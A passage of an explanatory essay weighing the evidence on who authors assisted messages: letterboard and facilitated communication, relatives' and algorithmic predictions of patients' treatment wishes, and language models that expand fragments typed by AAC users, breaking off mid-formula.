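*Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication* (Jaswal, Wayne and Golino, 2020) provides the best-known evidence of this kind. Nine experienced letterboard users, aged 14 to 26, wore glasses that recorded where they looked. A familiar assistant, who did not touch them, read them a text about the corpse flower or the discovery of Hawaii and asked 24 questions while holding the board.

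The nine participants pointed to about one letter a second, and 94% of the letters were correct for the word they were spelling. On average they looked at 71% of the correct letters before touching them, with a range from 32% for one person to 99% for another. They typically looked about half a second before touching the letter. All nine looked at correct letters in advance more often than in simulations with random looking. Six never looked at the assistant while spelling. The participants also paused before new words and moved faster between letters that often occur together in English, as fluent typists do.

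Jaswal and colleagues argue that cueing could not produce spelling this fast and accurate. The assistant would have to signal one of 26 letters every second, and the speller would have to notice, decode and act on each signal with hardly any mistakes. Picking one letter from 26 takes about 4.7 bits of information, or nearly five yes-or-no signals. It is hard to believe that anyone could send that many every second by tilting a piece of laminated paper.

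But a speller who can already spell needs far less help. After S-U-N-F-L she can finish "sunflower" alone, so a helper who wanted that answer might only have to nudge her towards the S. The study is strong evidence against the idea that a helper dictates every letter to someone who cannot spell, but much weaker evidence against the idea that the speller supplies the spelling and the helper influences which words she spells. The pauses between words do not show who chose them, because a helper composing the sentence might pause there too.

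More than half the questions required users to spell a word or give a fact that the assistant had just read out. The rest were requests for opinions or examples. Jaswal Lab's *Video Abstract, Summary and FAQs* describes one man who was asked to name something he was waiting for and spelled "Waiting for my dream girl". Nobody could check this answer against anything that only he knew. The same glasses could have recorded a much better test if the researchers had asked a few questions about something the assistant had not seen.

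Katharine Beals, a linguist and prominent critic, raises the separate objection that someone who can pronounce words and compose sophisticated sentences should be able to say those sentences aloud. The Transmitter's *Debate unfurls over inclusivity and authenticity in research* reports her point that all but one of the nine could say short phrases or sentences. She assumes that speaking is no harder for them than spelling, which the defenders deny. Her inference is unsafe because some people with aphasia can say a practised phrase but not a new one.

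### Spelling without a helper

Jaswal's next study used no helper. Thirty-one nonspeaking autistic teenagers and adults tapped letters as they lit up on a screen. On some trials, the experimenter first told them that the letters would spell a sentence such as "I should water the backyard today". Someone who can spell could then predict which letter would light up next. As a group, the participants were faster on these trials than on meaningless sequences, and 16 of the 31 showed this pattern individually.

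Beals replies in *Illusions of literacy in nonspeaking autistic people* that simpler and more direct literacy tests exist, and that the screen copied the layout of a letterboard, so practised users might have learned common movements without learning to read. Some autistic people are also fascinated by letters but understand little of what they read. Still, nobody held a board or prompted letters during these trials, so the trials are better evidence of the participants' own ability than the eye-tracking session was.

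That ability is necessary for writing a message but does not show that anyone has written one. The experimenter supplied the sentence, and the screen showed where to tap. *Jaswal et al. (2024)* states that the study "was not about authenticating any method of communication".

Jaswal and the engineer Diwakar Krishnamurthy, whose child uses rapid prompting, have also developed virtual letterboards, on which people select letters that a device displays in front of them. In one version, LetterBox, users select a letter by grabbing it and letting it go, so an accidental swipe does not count. *Can Jaswal's "LetterBoxes" substitute for letterboards?* disputes the premise that pointing is especially hard for nonspeaking autistic people. *Can HoloLens lessons liberate S2Ced individuals from their facilitators?* (2026) questions whether the spelling the developers report was independent.

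A helper can't tilt a board that stays fixed in virtual space, but if she can see the letters and talk to the user, she can still influence the spelling by saying "keep going" at the right moment. She would have much less influence if only the user could see the letters, and even less if she also left the room.

### Would a blind test be unfair?

Many spellers and practitioners refuse message-passing tests. They say that the tests are stressful, that stress makes failure more likely, and that nobody else has to prove themselves to sceptics before being heard. Beals asks why the same anxiety would not affect people wearing eye-tracking headgear. The comparison is imperfect because Jaswal's participants were doing a familiar kind of lesson. People may also find headgear easier to tolerate than a stranger who doubts that they can think.

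The bigger difficulty is that anxiety explains some failures much better than others. It could easily lead Maya to spell nothing, or nonsense, but it can't explain how she would know that the helper saw a key. A defender could argue that a frightened speller relies on her helper more than usual, so the test exaggerates the helper's influence at home. Anyone who argues this accepts that the helper can put words into the message, which leaves open how often the helper does so on an ordinary day.

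Jaswal and colleagues argue that someone might be able to write and still be bad at telling a helper things the helper doesn't know, because they have had little practice. Adults spend years prompting speaking children to report things the adults don't know, such as what happened at nursery. Nonspeaking children get little of this prompting, and letterboard lessons usually concern material that the helper knows.

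This is a good reason to let people practise before a test, but not to avoid testing them altogether, because much of the purpose of communication is to tell others things they don't know. If Maya cannot tell her helper about a boat, she may also be unable to tell her about a toothache or what a driver did on the way home.

### The spellers' own words

Many spellers have reportedly said that they write their own messages. *Why Wouldn't You Try It?* (2026), published by the Autistic Self Advocacy Network under Gregory Tino's name, describes 24 years of silence, credits Spelling to Communicate with saving his life, and calls disbelief the real danger. Austin (2026), in *How I Found My Voice As a Man With Nonspeaking Autism*, describes being thirsty but unable to make his hand reach for the cup.

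*Autism Spectrum News Issue platforms FC* objects that such statements are circular, because they count as the speller's testimony only if the method works. The objection is correct, but it does not show that the statements are false. Tino's statement is excellent evidence about his life if he wrote it, but the text cannot establish that he did.

The question of who writes the message is different for people who now type with nobody holding the board. Tito Mukhopadhyay went on to write and type on his own, and his mother says that about 15 of the thousands she has trained have done the same. *Independent typers exist* (Jaswal, Prizant and colleagues, 2026) also argues that some people type independently. Even Helen Tager-Flusberg, a Boston University researcher who accuses the methods' promoters of avoiding objective tests, has said that it is "anti-science" to deny that anyone in this group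 can communicate independently.

The few people who progressed from assisted to independent typing show that some people can use language well despite others' low expectations. Their progress does not show that they wrote their earlier, assisted messages, or that the thousands who still need a helper are writing their own. The scarcity of independent typists does not show that a helper is writing for everyone else, either, because someone might learn to choose words long before learning to manage a keyboard alone.

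The argument reached a much larger audience in April 2026, when *Upward Bound* became a New York Times bestseller. Its named author is Woody Brown, a nonspeaking autistic man who trained with Mukhopadhyay and communicates on a letterboard that his mother holds. He and his mother had appeared on *The Today Show*. *News Roundup Part II, January-July 2026* (2026), a critics' digest, describes a 15 April article in *The Atlantic* as often sceptical but inconclusive about whether Brown wrote the book.

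A few dozen blind trials would be better evidence of who wrote the book than a closer reading, which can't settle the question. Good prose shows that somebody can write, but both possible authors were present. Without the trials, we can't rule out that the mother's book is circulating under her son's name, or that strangers are calling a novelist's or memoirist's work a trick because of how he produces it. Either would wrong Brown more than anyone else.

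### What each mistake costs

Attributing a message to the wrong person can do serious harm. Wheaton's father and brother faced accusations that, on Shane's evidence, came from her facilitator. New Jersey prosecutors charged Anna Stubblefield, a Rutgers professor. According to jkancir's *The Plastic Letter Board*, she relied on facilitated communication to claim that a severely impaired man had consented to sex with her. If she wrote the messages attributed to him, he never gave that consent.

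Less visible harms may be more common. When a helper spells "I love it here" for a resident who keeps running to the door, the helper's words replace the resident's objection. Staff should not let an untested message override what a person plainly does. Families also put money and hope into the lessons, which cost $110 for 45 minutes with Mukhopadhyay. Critics worry that lessons take time from methods that people can use alone, although Jaswal's nine participants had already had an average of nearly 14 years of speech therapy.

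Wrongly dismissing someone's messages can deprive them of an education. Alex Le Pape asked his Pennsylvania school district to let him use a letterboard throughout the day, and it refused. Reimann, in *You Are the Expert on Your Preferred and Effective Communication* (2026), reports that he spent seven years in litigation. A federal appeals court held that a reasonable jury could find that the district had broken disability law by denying him the board without offering an effective alternative. The court did not find that he wrote his messages, but if he did, the district denied him his only good way of asking a question in class.

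The proof needed depends on the stakes, as with any inferred wish. Someone who receives an allegation of abuse, for example, should make sure the person is safe and look for other evidence, but should not treat the spelling as testimony until a blind test with a different helper supports it.

### A test both sides could accept

David Amaral, an autism researcher at the University of California, Davis, thinks both camps have become too dogmatic. He went to a conference to watch adults use letterboards and keyboards, and his impression was that there was little or no manipulation, though he calls this anecdotal and says he is no expert. As a journal editor, he then invited Jaswal, Prizant and colleagues to make their case. In *Why we need to study assisted methods to teach typing* (2026), they wrote that "more message passing studies are not what we have in mind". Amaral disagrees. He suspects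 the methods help some people, and considers message passing a very reasonable way to find out which ones, along with other measures and with enough participants to see who succeeds.

He seems to be right about this, and most of the defenders' complaints concern how researchers run the test. A test could address these by letting the speller keep her usual helper, board and room, practise for several weeks, and stop whenever she liked. In each trial, she would watch one of ten short videos, chosen at random, while the helper waited outside. The helper would then come in, and the speller would describe the video in as many words as she wanted. On other days they would watch together, to show whether she could do the task at all. A judge who did not know which video she had seen would match each message to one of the ten. The judge could match "water" to a video of a boat, and a misspelling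 would not matter.

If the speller contributed nothing, the messages would match the right video about one time in ten. Over 20 blind trials, six or more matches would happen by luck only about 1% of the time. A speller too nervous to communicate on half of the trials would still reach six about 98% of the time. With a hundred pairs, one might pass by luck, so every pair that passed would repeat the test with new videos. Researchers could use eye-tracking and film throughout to see whether Jaswal's measures distinguish the pairs who pass from those who don't.

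Critics and defenders would have to agree beforehand on the videos, the scoring and the pass mark, and then publish every pair's result. Alexandra Woolgar, a neuroscientist at the University of Cambridge who warns against underestimating nonspeaking people, is already running blinded tests of assisted spelling. Stephen Camarata of Vanderbilt University has called for a standard authorship protocol that scientific meetings would disclose the way they disclose conflicts of interest.

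If a speller and her helper passed, others would have good reason to take her messages seriously, with occasional checks when a lot depended on a message. If their answers matched the videos they had watched together but not the ones she had watched alone, nobody should rely on messages spelled with that helper to decide where she lives or whether she is accusing someone. She would still need a way to communicate, and the staff could go back to offering her two photographs and seeing which she picks.

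## How well relatives and algorithms predict treatment wishes

Suppose Martin, who is 74, is in a coma after a major stroke. His doctors need to know whether to restart his heart if it stops. He can't point to photographs or spell out words, and he never wrote down what he would want, so the doctors ask his wife, Helen. Under the standard of substituted judgment, she must try to choose what he would have chosen. Martin will probably never be able to tell her whether she was right. Because of cases like this, researchers have studied relatives' predictions with people who can still answer for themselves.

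### Counting matches

In a typical study, a person with capacity says what treatment they would want in an imagined illness, a relative predicts their answer, and the researcher counts the matches. Shalowitz and colleagues quote a scenario close to Martin's. The person has been in a coma for months after a stroke, needs a machine to breathe and is unlikely to wake. Should doctors try to revive them if their heart stops?

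Their figure for relatives' accuracy comes from a review of 16 such studies, which covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and produced 19,526 paired answers. The surrogates predicted patients' wishes correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen were no more accurate than the next of kin whom state law would have picked, and several studies found that doctors were less accurate than either group.

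More than 90% of the scenarios concerned treatment needed to save or sustain life, so the figure is weak evidence of how well relatives predict where somebody would like to live or who should wash them. It may also overstate how accurate relatives are in practice, because Helen has to decide in a hospital corridor, frightened and short of sleep, while a doctor explains things she has never heard of.

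For dementia, average accuracy is similar, but results vary widely between studies. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 34 articles, 26 of which examined how well surrogates could predict someone's wishes. The median agreement was 71%, and the middle half of the results lay between 64% and 75%. Average agreement on the same questionnaire was about 74% in one study of 401 pairs and 39% in another of 60 pairs.

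The lowest and highest results, 33% and 100%, both come from a single study of 14 pairs. All the relatives who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who only heard a description. The study is too small to be strong evidence, but relatives may predict incorrectly partly because they picture a different illness from the one the patient has in mind.

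One of the larger studies in the review, with 707 pairs, covered preferences about residential care, not life support. Relatives correctly predicted the preference of 79.5% of people without cognitive impairment but only 62.5% of people with it. Relatives may have understood the impaired group less well, or that group's answers may have been less stable, which would lower agreement even if relatives knew them well. Another study, of 267 pairs, found that carers usually knew which values mattered to the person but underestimated how much 16 of the 24 values mattered.

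The evidence is mixed on whether discussing treatment wishes beforehand helps surrogates predict them. Clayton and colleagues list a study of 300 patient-surrogate pairs in which surrogates who had discussed end-of-life care in detail with the patient had nearly twice the odds of predicting correctly. In a study of 2,750 pairs, such conversations made no difference to accuracy, and Shalowitz and colleagues also found no benefit. Families who talk about death may differ from other families in ways that explain the positive result.

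### Compared with what?

A coin toss is a poor baseline for judging relatives' 68% accuracy, because people's answers are rarely split evenly. Supporters of prediction software often use this 50% baseline. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024), for example, describes surrogates as only slightly better than chance. But in a national survey of 1,311 American adults, 75% would not want doctors to keep them alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Anyone who answers "no" for every patient will therefore be right 75% of the time. A relative who scored 68% on that question would do worse than this, though the same score would show real knowledge of the patient on a question that divides people evenly.

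Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule based on what most Americans want. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and doesn't want it otherwise. When a scenario gave no percentages, the prediction depended on whether the scenario described the outlook in hopeful or gloomy terms. In the scenarios where they could compare the rule with surrogates who knew the patient well, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%. Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier.

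Relatives and the rule can make the same number of mistakes but about different patients. The rule is wrong about every patient whose wishes are unusual, and a wife or daughter might get those patients right. The mistakes also differ in severity. Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, argues that wrongly recommending against resuscitation is worse than wrongly recommending it, because the patient dies, whereas doctors and families can review a decision to continue treatment.

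Suppose that 75 of 100 patients would refuse life support and 25 would want it, and that wrongly withholding it is five times as bad as wrongly giving it. If relatives predict correctly for 53 of the 75 and 15 of the 25, they are right 68% of the time.

| Who decides | Right | Wrongly withheld | Wrongly given | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold from everyone | 75 | 25 | 0 | 125 |
| Relatives | 68 | 10 | 22 | 72 |
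| Treat everyone | 25 | 0 | 75 | 75 |

The most accurate policy does the most harm, and the least accurate is nearly as good as relying on relatives. For someone who thinks months on a ventilator against one's will are as bad as an unwanted death, the two errors count equally, and withholding treatment from everyone does the least harm. A percentage of correct predictions is hard to interpret without knowing how many patients want treatment and how bad each kind of error is.

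### From a survey to a prediction

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a fuller version of the rule, called a patient preference predictor. Researchers would first survey a large sample of the population about many imagined illnesses and record characteristics such as each person's age, gender, religion and education. They would then calculate how these characteristics correlate with treatment choices. When Martin arrived in hospital, a doctor would enter his details and his condition, and the program would return a probability, such as an 80% chance that he would refuse resuscitation.

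*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) describes three roles that Rid and Wendler considered for that number. It could simply inform the conversation between Helen and the doctors. It could be a weak default, which the doctors follow unless she objects. Or it could be a strong default, which they follow unless there is a compelling reason to think it contradicts his values.

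Personal details improve such a program's accuracy only when they pick out a group in which most people choose differently from the majority of patients. Suppose 80% of women and 70% of men would refuse a treatment, and there are equal numbers of each. The best prediction for both is "refuse", so the program is right 75% of the time whether or not it knows the patient's sex. Such details can still be useful because doctors may need to know how likely refusal is. If wrongly withholding treatment is five times as bad as wrongly giving it, doctors should withhold it only when the chance of refusal exceeds five in six, or about 83%. A group in which 90% refuse would meet that threshold.

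Georg Starke and colleagues built a working predictor, published in *NEJM AI*, from the answers of 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey on ageing. They trained one model on demographic data, one on information likely to be in a hospital record, and one on richer information about the person's preferences. Each model predicted whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The researchers used fivefold cross-validation, splitting the respondents into five groups and testing on each group after training on the other four, so that no model was tested on people whose answers it was trained on. According to the Technical University of Munich's *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), accuracy reached 70.6% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, and all three models did better than the respondents' partners.

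The comparison with partners is fair because the models and the partners were predicting the same people's wishes. How much the models learned about individuals depends on how many respondents wanted resuscitation. If half did, 70.6% is about 21 points better than giving everyone the same answer, but if 68% did, it is less than three points better. The 1.3 points reflect only how much the result varied between the five groups, not how much a person's survey answer might differ from what they would want in intensive care.

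### A model of one person

Many critics object to demographic prediction even when it is accurate. They argue that if Martin would refuse resuscitation, it should be for his own reasons, which don't include what other retired men want. Earp and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, responded in 2024 by proposing a personalised predictor. Their example is a 26-year-old woman who is still in a vegetative state six months after her heart stopped. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue.

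The developers would fine-tune a general language model by training it further on the patient's emails, posts and medical records, and on any questionnaires or choice tasks she had completed. People close to her could add what they knew. The developers could give medically relevant material more weight by training the model on it more often. Doctors and family could then ask the model what she would want, how strongly, and how much say she would want her relatives to have.

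In April 2026 the group was still working on a prototype. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) argue from related research that it should work. They cite simulated agents that other researchers built from two-hour interviews with 1,052 people. The agents matched those people's answers to a social survey about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues write that something like 85% accuracy in medicine would be much better than most surrogates achieve.

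The 85% for simulated people and the 68% for relatives are different kinds of percentage. The 68% is the share of answers predicted correctly, while the 85% is measured against how often people repeat their own answers. If people repeat 80% of their answers, an agent that does 85% as well is right 68% of the time, the same as relatives. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) gives both kinds of percentage for another set of simulated people, which predicted 71.7% of answers correctly, or 87.7% of the human benchmark. It is also unclear how well models capture what sets one patient apart. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, puts language models at about 70% for average patient choices and treats individual choices as an open question.

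A direct test on medical choices would need a fair number of patients. If an agent averaged 80% accuracy across 12 patients, and its accuracy typically varied by 15 points between patients, its true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 90%. At 70%, it would be no more accurate on many end-of-life questions than assuming each patient wants what most patients want.

### Unhelpful or unnecessary?

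Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the personalised predictor fails even if the engineering succeeds. If the patient's digital records contain evidence of what she would want, such as a message telling a friend that she would hate to live on a feeding tube, her family can read it and doesn't need the model. The message is also better evidence than the model's output, because fine-tuning discards the date, the recipient and any sign that she was joking. If the records contain no such evidence, the model will still produce an answer, filling the gap with patterns from other people's writing. That answer would be a demographic guess, though it might be worded the way she would word it.

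Marchegiani proposes a search tool instead. It would find relevant passages in the patient's records, sort them into those for and against the treatment, and show them word for word with their dates and sources. Her family and doctors would interpret the passages.

Earp and colleagues partly answer this by suggesting that a predictor could also give evidence. It might point to an email in which a man said, after a friend's father had a stroke, that he would never want to live like that. But language models can make up such an email, so somebody would have to find the original, which makes the search tool the important part.

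The dilemma is weaker when the evidence consists of many faint clues. Suppose Martin never mentioned resuscitation, but five facts about him, such as his dread of hospitals and his refusal to be driven anywhere, each multiply the odds that he would refuse it by 1.5. If the clues are independent, together they multiply the odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. A search tool would return five passages that each prove little, and Helen would have to combine them in her head, which people do badly. Marchegiani could answer that the figure of 1.5 has to come from studying other people, which makes the prediction partly demographic. That is true, but Helen also relies on what she knows of people in general when she interprets her husband's habits.

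A sensible design would present the patient's own words separately from the estimate based on similar people, and label each. If a fine-tuned model blends them into one confident answer, the family cannot tell which they are hearing.

### When the prediction contradicts the person

Suppose Martin had signed a document asking to be resuscitated, but a predictor gives a 90% chance that he would refuse resuscitation. Funer and Hempeler argue that the document should take precedence, and the predictor's supporters agree. In the usual order of standards, expressed wishes come first, presumed wishes second, and best interests third. A prediction, however good, counts only as evidence of presumed wishes. The document is usually better evidence of what Martin wants. Funer and Hempeler also stress, following the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, that signing it was a decision, like signing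 a will, and not only a report of a preference for others to weigh.

Prediction is harder when the patient had reasons that others consider bad. Earp and colleagues agree with a critic that a predictor should aim at treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, which may differ from what he would have chosen. They think, for example, that doctors should not refuse a needed infusion on behalf of a man who would have turned it down because he feared needles. This view is humane, but it weakens the case for the technology. Researchers test predictors against the choices people state. Nobody has a record of the choices people would make without their fears, so predictions of those choices cannot be tested this way, and the designers must decide which fears to disregard.

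A prediction also must not replace asking a patient who may still be able to decide. If the stroke had left Martin awake with aphasia, he might be able to decide if given pictures, extra time and yes-or-no questions. A predictor could help choose which question to ask him first, but relying on its prediction instead of his answer would take the decision from him.

### Errors that fall on the same people

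A predictor can be accurate on average but often wrong about a minority. In a hypothetical hospital, 90% of patients belong to a group in which 80% would refuse a treatment, and the other 10% belong to a group in which only 40% would. A program that predicts refusal for everybody is right 76% of the time. But it is wrong about 60% of the smaller group, who would go without treatment they wanted if doctors followed its predictions.

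Giving the program each patient's group raises overall accuracy by only two points, to 78%, but it cuts the smaller group's error rate from 60% to 40%. The errors for that group are now cases of unwanted treatment. However, the hospital would then be basing treatment decisions partly on patients' race or religion.

It may also perpetuate an injustice. Ahmad notes that Black patients in America are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of long-standing mistrust. A program trained on those records would learn and repeat the difference. Forcing it to recommend such orders equally often for both groups would be no better, because some of the difference reflects real preferences. Ahmad suggests penalising wrongly withheld treatment more heavily in training, and investigating why the groups differ before correcting for it. Relatives have biases too, but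 Helen's affect only Martin, while a program's affect patients in every hospital that uses it.

### Wishes that change with illness

All these studies compare a prediction with what someone wants while well, but people may want something else once they are ill. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, cite research suggesting that only 70% of preferences about end-of-life care are stable over time, even among people with an advance directive.

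A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If a predictor is right about 80% of healthy people's answers to a yes-or-no question, and 30% of people later change their minds, it will match the later wish in 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62%, of cases. The second term covers people whose first answer it got wrong but who later switched to the answer it predicted. By the same arithmetic, relatives who are right about 68% of healthy answers would match 57% of later wishes, and a written directive that records the healthy answer perfectly would match 70%. The calculation assumes that changes of mind are unrelated to prediction errors, so it may underestimate the accuracy of, for example, a wife who has watched her husband adapt to illness before.

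Ahmad calls treating old values as current ones the "frozen self" error, and recommends that people date and update what they tell such a system. This works only while they can still do so. Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are about to lose capacity. Researchers would compare predictions from older data with what these people say just before losing capacity and, if they recover, afterwards. That would be a much better test than another survey of healthy volunteers, though people who recover may not remember what they wanted at the worst point, or may have changed because of the experience.

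### What relatives want from a predictor

For *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022), a single interviewer spoke to 26 people who had recently made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult. Twenty-one would support using a preference predictor if it made surrogates more accurate. One said, "Two heads are better than one, my grandma always told me". A woman who was deciding for her husband of more than 60 years thought a predictor might reassure people that they were not alone.

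Twenty-four of the 26 also said that the surrogate should decide whether and how to use the tool. Five feared that hospitals might otherwise use predictions to deny expensive care, and one worried about bias. Two of the five who opposed the tool wanted to choose what was medically best, whatever the patient would have said. Such people may be good carers, but they are not applying substituted judgment, so a more accurate prediction would not help them decide.

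Howard and colleagues point out that most patients in earlier research, by contrast, preferred whichever method predicted their wishes most accurately, even if it was harder on their families. Patients could write down in advance whether they want a predictor used. Otherwise, the relatives with the most reason to consult one may be the least inclined to. Several of those interviewed saw no need for a predictor because they believed they already knew what the patient wanted, but the accuracy studies show that people can know a patient for a long time and still misjudge their wishes.

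### Using the tools before capacity is lost

A prediction is much safer while the person can still correct it. Some commentators on the personalised predictor have proposed having it draft an advance directive for the person to edit and sign, which would turn a guess into an expressed wish. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a tool that works partly this way, learning from structured scenarios how someone weighs a longer life against comfort, independence and the burden on others. *PreCare* (2025) presents three AI assistants meant to help people explore their values and understand their options.

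Decades of efforts to get people to plan ahead have had limited success, and Earp and colleagues cite a review that found no evidence that planning makes patients more likely to receive the care they want. Funer and Hempeler accept that results have been mixed but blame poor timing, shallow conversations and forms that are hard to find. They would rather developers fix these problems than refine predictions.

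People can also agree with a tool for the wrong reason. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which 15 people trained an AI agent as their proxy and agreed with its decisions 86.7% of the time. Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves* reports that in about 12% of cases participants adopted the agent's view after first opposing it, and that the researcher warns against treating the 86.7% as success. A participant may change her mind because the agent has reminded her of something she cares about or because its argument is persuasive, and the agreement rate rises in both cases. Researchers could separate the two by asking people to write down their answers before they see the agent's, and again a month later.

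### People who never stated a wish

Everything so far depends on Martin having once been able to say what he wanted, even if nobody asked him. All the patients in Howard and colleagues' study had once had capacity. Young children have never had it. In *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026) ask whether a predictor could instead estimate what a child will think as an adult.

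They consider the idea most promising for children who will probably gain capacity later. Hannah Jones, whose case made the news in Britain in 2008, refused a heart transplant as a girl. She later accepted one, and at 18 she said she was glad she had changed her mind. If her doctors could have foreseen that, they would have had some reason to press her. But Wilkinson and colleagues point out that a forced operation might have hardened her opposition, and that she might have changed her mind because the doctors left her free to refuse. The choice helps create the later preference, so there may be no single preference to predict.

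The evidence would also be lopsided, because a database of adult opinions could include people who received a transplant as children and now approve of it or regret it, but not those who died without one. Checking a prediction about a two-year-old would take at least 16 years. She also has no emails or other writing to base a prediction on, so it could show her parents only how adults from similar backgrounds feel about such decisions. That may help them judge her interests, but it reveals nothing about her in particular.

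Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that prediction is probably inappropriate for people who will never have capacity. No adult with capacity has ever been in their position, so there is nobody to survey, and the values of people without a severe cognitive impairment are a doubtful guide to theirs. Decisions should rest on the person's best interests, with some weight given to what they seem to want now.

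The simple rule that Shalowitz and colleagues tested could make wrong predictions if someone ignored this advice. It predicts that patients do not want life-saving treatment if they will be permanently unable to reason, remember or communicate. They designed it for people who had lost capacity, and it reflects how healthy Americans feel about losing those abilities. For a man of 30 with a lifelong profound disability, who likes music and warm baths and has never spoken, it could predict that he would refuse treatment for every serious illness. It could make the same mistake about a nonspeaking woman who understands everything said to her, if whoever entered her details mistook her silence for an inability to communicate.

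A more modest prediction may still be possible for him. Wilkinson and colleagues mention forecasting whether someone who will always lack capacity would later regret a decision, but give such forecasts no formal role. They also note that how much a patient will resist a treatment affects whether it is worth imposing. Staff could write down a prediction of how well he will tolerate a feeding tube, based on how he tolerated a drip, a cast or a dental brace, and then see whether he pulls the tube out or leaves it alone. His reaction could prove the prediction wrong, though it would not show what he would choose if he could weigh the alternatives.

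## Trials of AI that completes or rebuilds a user's message

Treatment predictors are for people who can no longer answer, but many other people can give part of an answer, such as two pictures on a board, the first letters of a sentence, or a word close to the one they want. A language model can turn such a fragment into a full sentence within seconds. The sentence will almost always be fluent, so fluency is not evidence that the person meant it.

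### From two symbols to a sentence

A language model estimates how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far. Multiplying these estimates gives the probability of a whole sentence:

*P*(*w*₁, …, *w*ₙ | *c*) = *P*(*w*₁ | *c*) × *P*(*w*₂ | *c*, *w*₁) × … × *P*(*w*ₙ | *c*, *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁).

The *w*s are the words of the sentence, and *c* is everything the model is given before it starts writing. In a communication aid, *c* includes the user's fragment, an instruction to expand it, and any notes about the user, the place or the conversation. The model writes one word at a time and can produce several candidate sentences by choosing different words.

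Suppose a girl called Nadia touches the symbols "want" and "out". From the symbols alone, a model might give a 60% chance that she wants to go outside, 30% that she wants to leave wherever she is, and 10% that she wants something taken out of something else. Then someone tells the model that she is at a noisy party with her hands over her ears. If that is six times as likely when she wants to leave as when she wants either of the other things, leaving becomes the most likely meaning. If she is instead poking at the onion in her sandwich, and that is 20 times as likely when she wants it removed, the most likely meaning is that she wants the onion taken out.

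| Expansion | No context | Noisy party | Poking at the onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I want to go outside." | 60% | 24% | 21% |
| "I want to get out of here." | 30% | 72% | 10% |
| "I want the onion taken out." | 10% | 4% | 69% |

Nadia touched the same two symbols each time. The ranking changed because of information about the scene from someone else or a camera. If her aide had typed "Nadia loves the garden", the first sentence would have moved up regardless of what she wanted. The list also leaves out "I don't want to go out", which she might well mean if her board has no symbol for "not".

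### Effort saved and control lost

Most of this technology began with people who can spell but can hardly move. Many have amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys muscle control, and type by looking at letters on a screen. *Multi-System Cognitive Steering for Generative Communication* (Lacosse, Tano and McNamee, 2026) puts eye-gaze typing at roughly ten words a minute, compared with about 150 for speech. Some people type even more slowly. *It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026) gives two words a minute as an example.

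Suppose a woman wants to type a sentence of 30 letters. She enters only the first letter of each of its seven words, and reading the model's list of suggested sentences takes as much effort as typing another five letters. If her sentence is on the list, her total effort equals typing 12 letters. If it isn't, she must also type all 30. When the chance that it is on the list is *p*, her average effort is 12 + 30(1 − *p*), so abbreviating saves effort on average whenever *p* is above 40%.

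If the list contains a sentence that is almost right, she has to type 30 more letters, or about six words, to reject it. That takes 36 seconds at ten words a minute and three minutes at two. The slowest typists therefore gain the most from suggestions but also take the longest to reject one.

SpeakFaster (Cai and colleagues, 2024) was an early system for people with ALS who type by eye gaze. The user types a heavily abbreviated sentence, and a language model expands it using the conversation so far. *Your voice is your voice* (Xu, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) reports that SpeakFaster saved 57% more movements than an ordinary predictive keyboard in an offline simulation. KWickChat, an older system built on the much weaker GPT-2, expanded keywords into replies and cut keystrokes by about 71%. Counts of movements don't include the effort of reading suggestions, and a simulation cannot show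 whether a tired person would accept a sentence that was only close to what they meant.

### How much context helps

Lacosse and colleagues measured how much context helps a language model rebuild a shortened sentence. They cut every word of a sentence down to its first letter, except for ten common words such as "the" and "not". They asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro for its five best guesses at the sentence, and a second language model judged whether any of them meant the same as the original.

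Some of the sentences came from 150 conversations between people about photographs. For opening lines, Gemini's five guesses included the right meaning 73% of the time when it had a description of the speakers' personalities and the objects in the picture, about twice the rate without context. Replies were easier to guess because the model had the previous line, and context added about 13 percentage points. The best result, 88%, came from sentences that a language model had written for invented scenes.

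The 88% figure overstates how well the model would work in a real communication aid. Lacosse and colleagues chose an object, a mood and a purpose for each sentence and had a model write something to fit them. They then gave the same facts to the model that had to guess the sentence. No communication aid will have such a neat summary of what its user is about to say. The 73% figure is a better guide because people wrote those sentences, although the researchers had removed slang and grammatical errors and kept only lines of two to seven words. No AAC user took part, so neither figure reflects typing errors or the difficulty of finding the right sentence in the list.

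The study also compared two ways of supplying context. The usual way is to write it into the prompt. The other, called activation steering, changes the numbers inside the model while it works. The researchers ran a smaller open model on the same fragment with and without the context, and subtracted one set of internal activations from the other to get a vector *v*. They then added this to the activations *h* of the model without context as it wrote:

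*h*′ = *h* + *αv*,

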